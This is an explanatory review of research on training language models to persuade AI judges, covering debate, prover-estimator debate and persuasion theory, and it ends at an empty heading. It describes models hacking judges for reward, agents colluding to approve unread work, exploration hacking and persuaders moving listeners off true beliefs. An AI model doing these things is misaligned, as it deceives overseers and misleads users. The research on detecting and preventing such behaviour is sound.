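# Does training models to persuade an evaluator produce sound reasoning, reward hacking or collusion?

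## Rewarding persuasion and measuring correctness

Training a model to persuade an evaluator is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model earns reward whenever another model, the judge, accepts its answer, explanation or side of an argument. Developers use it when they have no reference answers. A program can compare the answer to a competition mathematics problem with a reference answer, and training on such comparisons is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). No program can do the same for the summary of a long document or for open-ended research, two examples from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). For these tasks, a model's judgment can supply the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

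A model trained to persuade a judge may learn to reason soundly if that is the easiest way to convince the judge. But it may instead learn the judge's weaknesses, or models set to check one another may learn to approve each other's errors. The reward rises in all three cases, so researchers need another measurement to tell which has happened.

### From question to weight update

In each round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a question. The judge reads both and gives a verdict, which a program converts into a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that determine the probability of each next word, to make highly rewarded responses more likely. The judge is usually frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training.

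Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this loop on mathematics problems, with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as the policy and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The policy reasons in a hidden section and then writes a solution, and the judge is shown only the solution. The judge votes eight times on each solution and the reward is the average vote, so six acceptances give 0.75. Averaging reduces the randomness of single verdicts but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes all eight times.

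Many experiments of this kind use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose four solutions earn 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The average is 0.50, so the update makes the 0.75 solution more likely and the 0.25 solution less likely. If the 0.75 solution contains an error stated confidently and the 0.25 solution is right but badly explained, the update is the same, because the calculation doesn't use the ground truth (the known correct answer).

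Reward therefore measures whether the judge accepts a response. It measures correctness only to the extent that the judge is accurate on the responses the policy is currently writing, and testing the judge before training covers only an untrained model's responses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the risk of reward hacking changes during training because the policy keeps adapting to whatever earns reward.

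Some researchers treat persuasion as the goal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model to persuade over several turns in settings that include healthcare and financial advice. A frozen listener model fully accepted its case 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model they tested. These rates measure only persuasion, since a listener can fully accept bad financial advice.

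### Three arrangements

In single-persuader training, one model argues to the judge without an opponent. Papers also call this consultancy or, when they compare it with a more elaborate method, the RLAIF baseline. The judge may give one overall verdict or apply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria on which the response does well.

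Debate training adds a critic that argues against the proposer's answer, and the judge reads both before deciding. If the proposer's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so each vote for one counts against the other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. In the DeepMind version, a single model plays both roles under different prompts, and in some runs the proposer also writes a rebuttal. In their plain-language account of the same work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the proposer's first answer matters once training is over. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the proposer's first answers are correct.

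An explainer can instead be rewarded for how well a listener model uses its explanation, for example to solve the problem. A confident but empty explanation might win a judge's approval and still leave a listener unable to proceed. But a listener can also follow a clear explanation to a wrong answer, so whether this reward favors truth depends on what counts as success.

### Reward hacking, judge hacking and collusion

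Reward hacking means gaining reward through errors in the reward signal without doing the intended task any better. Fooling a judge is one example. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, also lists writing programs that pass only the visible test cases and tampering with the environment in which code runs. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. A proposer does this by getting the judge to accept wrong answers, and a critic does it by getting the judge to reject right ones.

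Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version. They write the judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever the judge likes for reasons unrelated to the task, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Hacking occurs when the average bias term grows during training while average true quality stays level or falls. This fairly strict definition excludes a model that improves a little while its bias term grows a lot, even though its score badly overstates its progress. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as a single output whose training reward is above a set threshold while its true reward is below another. This lets researchers count hacks even in a run where overall quality is improving.

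Models that should check each other collude when they approve or protect each other's unsupported work, whether by agreement or by learned habit. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studies collusion in a game for two agents. Each agent completes a task, then reviews the other's work, which it may accept only after reading the complete work log. The log is too long for the message limit, so the rules only permit the agents to reject. After each episode, however, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the actual correctness of the work. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting blindly earns an expected 10p points and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The untrained model solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive when both agents accept without reading the log.

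This arrangement involves no intent to deceive, and most of the approved work is correct. But the work is no longer being checked, and its accuracy would not reveal that. Debate training should discourage the arrangement because its rewards are opposed, so a critic that does not challenge the proposer gives up its own reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They argue for training on the grounds that it starts with models that do not collude and then discourages them from starting to.

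### Answer, reasoning and verdict

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, through invalid reasoning. A judge has to decide whether the right answer is enough to accept the solution.

Under the rules of Kenton and colleagues, the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the argument holds, so it should accept a correct answer even when the argument contains an error. A judge that finds an error still has to work out the answer for itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than locating an error and that it removes some of the advantage that theory promises for debate. They also note that their accuracy measure would credit a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning, and that RLVR has the same problem. A rise in accuracy on such a test is therefore only indirect evidence of sounder arguments.

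A judge can make correct decisions for bad reasons. It can accept a right answer because it is long, or reject a wrong one because the critic sounded confident, and both decisions count towards its accuracy. Papers also differ in whose accuracy they report, so similar figures can measure different things. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer's answers peaked at about 75% correct under debate training. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report that AI judges of debates picked the right one of two answers on 76% of questions.

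### What researchers expect

Irving and his co-authors assumed that in a debate telling the truth is easier than lying. Khan and colleagues found support for this on reading-comprehension questions where the debaters could see the text and the judge could not. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The researchers used best-of-N, sampling N arguments and keeping the one that a preference model, standing in for the judge, rated highest, without updating any weights. This is easier than training, but it can only pick from what the model already writes.

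Brown-Cohen and Kenton start from the less hopeful premise that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that flaws might be easy to learn because a trick that works on the judge may work on every question, whereas mathematical skill is specific to the problem at hand, so the trick should generalize better. But a policy does not always learn to exploit a judge's flaws. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, the policy exploited them in six of eight settings but never in the other two, perhaps because the favored behavior was so rare in its responses that training had little to reinforce.

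Much of the evidence suggests that the outcome depends on the judge and on the rules of the exchange. Khan and colleagues applied the same kind of optimization to lone advisers. It helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, so judges became less accurate as the advisers became more persuasive. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a related pattern without any training, on claims about Covid and climate. A lone adviser raised the accuracy of AI judges when it was right and lowered it sharply when it was wrong, while two debaters gave steadier results. Adding an opponent doesn't guarantee accurate judgments, however. Kenton and colleagues' main result favors debate, but they believe that debate training also leads to judge hacking by default unless the designers restrict the players. In their own runs, they had to cap the length of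 the critic's text.

### Telling persuasiveness from correctness

The most direct way to measure correctness is to choose questions with known answers and keep those answers out of the reward. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason. They train on the judge's votes and use an answer checker only for measurement. Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge, though, and the team warns that in subjective domains a judge may find it substantially harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

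Researchers who know the correct answers can sort the judge's mistakes into false acceptances, where it accepts a wrong answer, and false rejections, where it rejects a right one, which harm training in different ways. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, but the error hardly spread to others. The greater harm was that the model never learned to abstain. With one lenient judge, it gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a model trained with the answer key.

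False rejections spread much further. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, all of which it had known before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused. The loss was not visible in overall accuracy or the abstention rate.

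The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines both kinds of error in one number. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong answers that it rejects. FP counts the false acceptances and FN the false rejections. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as a working sign of reward hacking.

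In an invented example, a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and the judge votes once on each answer. At the start, the judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones, so the reward is 66/100 = 0.66 and the MCC is (60 × 24 − 6 × 10) / √(66 × 70 × 30 × 34), or about 0.64. The table compares this with two other cases on the same 100 questions, one where the proposer has learned to hack the judge and one where a critic has.

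| | Correct, accepted (TP) | Correct, rejected (FN) | Wrong, accepted (FP) | Wrong, rejected (TN) | Proposer's reward | MCC | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 10 | 6 | 24 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 70% |
| Proposer hacks the judge | 68 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Critic hacks the judge | 20 | 50 | 2 | 28 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 70% |

The answers are equally good in every row. Someone who watched only the reward would think they had become much better when the proposer hacks and much worse when the critic does. The judge's plain accuracy does little to reveal the proposer's hack. It falls from 84% to 74%, and a judge that accepted everything would still score 70%, because 70% of the answers are right.

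MCC can also mislead. Suppose that, from the starting row, the proposer learns to solve exactly the 24 problems on which the judge used to catch its errors, and the judge accepts the new solutions. Now 94 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 84 of them, along with the 6 wrong answers it could never detect. The reward is 0.90, but the MCC drops to about −0.08 because the only errors left are those the judge always missed. The proposer has not exploited the judge. A falling MCC is therefore a sign of hacking only when accuracy fails to rise with the reward, so it is worth plotting all three, as the DeepMind team does.

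#### A second judge

When a task has no reference answers, researchers can score the trained model with a judge that wasn't used in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) explains that the training judge's score is bound to rise, so the rise doesn't show whether quality improved. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a version of this check that runs during training. Every 20 steps, the researchers grade the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and watch for a growing gap between the scores. A constant difference in how generous the judges are would not make the gap grow.

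Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models from different families as a reference panel. They took the rubric criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three models rejected. When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. Because a criterion counts only if the whole panel rejects it, the true rate of undeserved credit is probably higher. The researchers call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth.

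That caution is justified, because judges from different laboratories can make the same mistake. When one of Yue and Vance's judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Training on the majority vote of five judges did not prevent the failure on the former-state capitals. A panel can also miss what its rubric leaves out. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a stronger judge, judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the responses without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less factually correct.

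Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by adding a known flaw to the reward. Their training reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response shows a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and they record the two parts separately. This lets them identify the step at which the policy began to exploit the bonus, which ranged from about 68 to 478. The ordinary judge may also have biases, but the method reveals only the flaw they added.

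#### Arguing both sides

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater may win because it was assigned an easier one. Khan and colleagues therefore have each debater argue a question twice, once for each answer, and average the two win rates. For example, if a debater wins 80% of the time with the correct answer and 40% of the time with the wrong one, its persuasiveness is 60%, and its win rate is 40 percentage points higher when it argues for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues also show each debate to the AI judges in both orders, because such judges tend to favor answers in a particular position on the page. If a lone adviser also argues once for each answer and the judge always believes it, the judge's accuracy will be exactly 50%.

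*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also separates cases where a model argues for the position it held beforehand from cases where it argues against it. A model may argue poorly against its own view, and its losses would then look like an advantage for the truth. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer chooses its own answer and defends it. Tests with assigned sides can show how well a judge resists a good case for a wrong answer, but not whether a proposer in training would choose to make such a case.

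## When theory expects truth to win

Whether a persuader gains by arguing for a wrong answer depends on what the judge can check and who argues back. Economists and computer scientists have studied both factors by assuming that players always find the strategy that earns them the most. Trained models don't always find it, but the theory shows what would have to be true for honest argument to be the winning strategy.

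### A lone persuader

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyze a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict. The prosecutor gains 1 from any conviction. The judge gains 1 from a correct verdict, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

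Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 defendants out of 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately imprecise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then implies a 50% probability of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60. No investigation could produce more convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 are.

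The judge knows how the investigation works and reasons about it correctly, but half of her convictions are wrong. She gets 70 of the 100 cases right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. A lone persuader therefore has a reason to make the evidence less informative, even when it can't lie and the judge reasons correctly.

Unlike the prosecutor, a language model such as Liu and colleagues' trained persuader does not have to report honestly, and a judge may overlook that the persuader selected the evidence. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a judge who makes this mistake and takes each piece of evidence at face value. The persuader knows the truth and earns a reward when the judge adopts its answer.

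Suppose the judge starts 90% confident in a wrong answer, and one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of whichever answer it supports by about 2.7. Evidence for the truth would raise the truth's odds from 1:9 to 2.7:9, and the judge would still choose the wrong answer. The persuader does better by agreeing with the judge from the start. With more rounds the persuader could establish the truth, but Sornwanee points out that it won't necessarily do so.

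### What a rival changes

Now suppose a defense attorney who wants acquittals can order further investigations, and the judge sees those results too. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are innocent, so the attorney gains from a test that separates them from the guilty. The test cuts convictions from 60 to 30, and the prosecutor can't withdraw the new information. If the judge were about to acquit someone whose guilt was still uncertain, the prosecutor would have the same reason to investigate further. One side or the other therefore gains from more investigation until the judge knows who is guilty.

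This result depends on generous assumptions. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) assumes that the persuaders have no private information at the start, choose their investigations publicly and send only messages that the judge can verify. Each persuader can choose any investigation, including one correlated in any way with a rival's. Under these conditions, a persuader can always add information but never remove what a rival has revealed, and competition tends to leave the judge better informed.

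When persuaders have fewer investigations to choose from, adding a rival may not reveal more information. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that, in general, competition can either increase or decrease the information revealed. They identify a condition on the investigations available to each persuader under which rivals always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) considers competing persuaders who each disclose information only about the quality of their own proposal. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit as that number approaches infinity.

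In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion*, people behaved roughly as the theory predicts. A lone persuader used an imprecise signal, and the receiver followed its suggestions. Two persuaders who revealed information one after the other disclosed more in total.

In a debate between language models, however, the debaters may have information that the judge lacks, and they can make false statements. An opponent improves the judge's verdict only if it can expose a false statement in a way that the judge can follow.

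### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game designed to make it possible for truth to win. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither debater has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one.

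The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own).

In one of the paper's examples, two debaters recommend a vacation, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and never covers beaches, prices or the weather in Hawaii. But if both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best reply at every point, so the result is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly,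 a novice can learn which of two Go players is probably better by watching one game and counting the score.

#### Checking one step

A debate about counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question that would take too long to check in full. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The critic asks how many are in the lower half. The proposer says four, which is correct, and so commits itself to three between 9 and 16, where there are only two. The critic picks that half, and the proposer has to divide it again. It claims one prime from 9 to 12, which is correct, and two from 13 to 16, which is not. After two more divisions, it has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that one number and rules against the proposer.

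The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. Each division halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 divisions. The proposer can't avoid detection by moving its error from one half to the other, because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one persuader supplies a proof for it to check, it can answer those in NP. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can answer those in PSPACE, the problems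 that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the prime-counting problem and perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. It also assumes that the judge's algorithm suits the problem and that the judge carries it out without error. The researchers call the result an analogy and leave open whether people judge well enough for honesty to be the best strategy.

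#### An early test

The same paper includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that identified the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing six pixels in total. The judge chose the honest program's digit on 88.9% of the images.

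The programs found their moves by searching ahead rather than by training, and they couldn't lie about the pixels. Even in this simple game, strong play exploited weaknesses in the judge and the rules. The honest program won only 74.4% of the time when the rules didn't make the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest program couldn't show the blank space that would have ruled out an 8.

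#### A small advantage for the truth

Sornwanee shows how much can depend on the claim that lying is harder. In his model, several agents who know the truth take turns choosing between two answers, and each sees the earlier choices. If they disagree, they present evidence and the judge picks an answer. The judge then rewards one of the agents who gave the winning answer. Each agent also has a slight preference about whether the judge is right.

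With two agents, both give whichever answer has slightly stronger evidence, whether it is true or false, even when they would slightly prefer the judge to choose the other one. With three agents no tie is possible, so their slight preference for the judge to be right or wrong decides the outcome, regardless of the strength of the evidence. The model is highly simplified and assumes that every agent perfectly anticipates the others. But it shows that competition alone doesn't favor truth, and that agents who agree on a wrong answer never reach the stage of arguing about it.

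### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, the critic has to know which half contains the error. For very large ranges, this takes an enormous amount of computation. The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters can do it, but real models have limits that a dishonest proposer can exploit.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in experiments with human debaters and described it in 2020. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with the computing power available, even if both know it is there. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two large primes.

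Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Finding them is so hard that the security of RSA encryption depends on it. The proposer claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The critic can tell that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but not which one, so it must guess, and the proposer splits the chosen interval into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that the critic's chosen interval contains a factor is one in a million.

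The judge can't solve this by ruling against any proposer whose whole argument can't be checked, because long but sound arguments would then fail. An honest proposer defending a number that really is prime could divide the intervals in the same way, and the critic would also fail to find a flaw. But if the critic loses whenever it fails to find an error, false arguments succeed.

An earlier reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoids the problem by giving up the step-by-step division. In its version of debate, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even when its computing time is limited. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. For a large piece of software, the proposer would have to document how and why every part works, while in the original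 kind of debate the debaters could concentrate on one disputed function.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore the step-by-step division but no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. The proposer, here called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

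1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the statement in question is true. The prover earns a small initial reward according to how well its answer agrees with that probability.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover divides the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. A program draws a set of answers at random from these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would follow.
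5. The prover wins or loses its bet according to how this result compares with the estimator's earlier probability. The estimator's reward is the exact opposite.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from the bet. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The reward for each bet is

reward = w × b × (c − p)

where p is the estimator's earlier probability and c is 1 if the claim follows from the randomly drawn answers and 0 if it doesn't. The bet b is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and w is a weight that grows from round to round. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.7, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.9. A prover that bet "too low" gains 0.2w on average, and one that bet "too high" loses the same amount. The estimator therefore pays for being inconsistent, but only if the prover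 can tell in which direction it is wrong.

In the example of the large number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime, and it gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. A prover that picks an interval and bets that 90% is too low will gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator no longer has to find the factor, as long as its probabilities reflect its uncertainty about where the factor is.

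#### The stability assumption

A dishonest estimator could give the same answer about a number that really is prime. It would be badly wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so an honest prover would gain little by exposing it. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusion isn't sensitive to small errors in the subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property ρ-stability. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning two of the eight favorable studies at random removes the majority, and each of the eight has a one in four chance of being overturned. This changes the conclusion with certainty at ε = 1/4, so ρ is 4. It stays at 4 with many more studies, as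 long as two thirds are favorable. If an argument needs all 12 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 12, because one error makes the conclusion wrong, and placing it at random gives each subclaim a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong.

Arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence tend to be stable. Mathematical proofs tend not to be, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply versions that a computer can check. If the only argument the prover can find is less stable than the protocol allows, the prover may lose even though it is right. The researchers regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one.

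#### What the theorem guarantees

Under these conditions, an honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore earn only about 60% of what an honest one is sure to earn. This is a statement about averages, and the judge may still be misled on particular questions.

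The guaranteed difference can be very small. With ρ equal to 4 and five rounds, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4,096, while a single bet in the last round can win or lose up to 1. Training would need very many debates to detect this difference, though still far fewer than if the critic picked subclaims at random. The number of subclaims per round must also stay small, because the estimator needs a probability for every combination of answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations.

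The proof also leaves open how to obtain the estimator. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run", because every correction requires knowing the true answers. They have proved that a good enough estimator of limited size exists, but not that a training algorithm would find it. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

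### Does training get there?

Irving and colleagues doubted in 2018 that training would settle at the equilibrium. They knew of no theory explaining why models that learn by playing against each other should converge on optimal play. They described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that when one starts lying again, it wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, because their theorem applies to an estimator that has already adapted to the prover it faces.

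In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) followed this advice in what they describe as the first full attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The main claim in each debate was that a certain option was correct. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Stronger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking the final subclaims several times and taking a majority vote.

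The estimator learned after every iteration from these models' verdicts on the subclaims. It was graded by Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (0 or 1), so lower is better. The prover learned every fifth iteration through GRPO. It was rewarded for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers, and penalized for moving too far from the original model.

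Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it was given the passage.

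Guan and Hou's experiment is better evidence that learning never started than that it led to a bad equilibrium. They report in their abstract that the players converged to degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or no longer providing useful information. But the prover's KL divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly changed and had not learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

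Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because the reward was too noisy to guide learning. In their account, incoherent subclaims made the verdicts unreliable, which made the estimator worse and left the prover with even less to learn from. But the main runs lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover received only about 20 updates. The debates were also shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They describe two comparison systems, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary debate, but give no results for either. They recommend making the verdicts reliable and training the estimator separately before training the two players together again.

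### The premises of a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. The developer would have to show that training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate, that such play is mostly honest, that the agent stays mostly honest in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

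Rewards can stop rising before training reaches the best possible play, because training may have settled on strategies that are only better than the nearest alternatives. A model might also avoid trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They don't know how to rule this out and describe it as a major gap. As one check, they suggest freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the prover wasn't holding back.

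Buhl and colleagues try to show that the best strategy in the debate is honest by comparing the debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge rules on every possible argument and counterargument. The debate must reach nearly the same answers with a fraction of the work, which requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The conclusions must also be stable, but Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of this blank.

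Even the full procedure could be wrong. A debater might use a term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final subclaims wouldn't notice. Judges may also have systematic biases, for example toward certain kinds of claims, which would not average out over training. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, a model simulates the human judges, so the simulation has to be accurate too. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest requirements to meet.

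They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. In the argument, the agent works in a data center with no outside connection, which the company resets after each task. Training continues throughout so that debate can correct new errors as they appear. The argument covers only uses in which harm would take many bad actions, because correction would come too late if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

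## Training to persuade when nobody argues back

In single-persuader training, there is no opponent to point out what the persuader has left out or made up. Several groups have trained models this way, with the listener's reaction as all or nearly all of the reward. Their experiments differ mainly in how well anyone can check what the persuader says.

### Moving a listener's opinion

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion into a training task. A persuader receives a claim, usually on a controversial topic, and tries to raise a listener model's support for it. The listener rates its support on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the persuader's gain is the number of points by which that rating rises. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700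 examples, with a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the listener.

In three-round conversations, training raised the average gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points. This is close to the 0.44 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training, but far below the 1.27 for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. When the trained model could send the same listener only one message, it gained almost nothing (0.03 points).

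The choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before any training, the small persuader moved a Mistral model by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama listener. Training raised this shift to as much as 1.67. With a Qwen model as the listener, training raised the shift only from 0.80 to at most 0.87.

Cheng and You suggest that the persuader had not simply learned to exploit one model, because the improvement carried over to listeners that took no part in training. The result does support this, but the persuader could still have exploited a weakness that several models share. Yue and Vance's judges, for example, often rejected the same correct answers. Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviewers generally found the listener's changes of position reasonable. But the persuader in those conversations was DeepSeek-R1, so the review doesn't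 cover what the small model learned.

The gain does not measure whether the claim is true, whether the persuader's evidence was accurate, or whether that evidence justified the change. The score depends only on the listener's final position, so a persuader gets the same score for talking a listener out of a correct opinion as for correcting a mistake of the same size. Listeners can be talked out of even settled facts. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) recounts earlier work in which models under sustained persuasion asserted that the Earth is flat.

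### Customers, voters and readers

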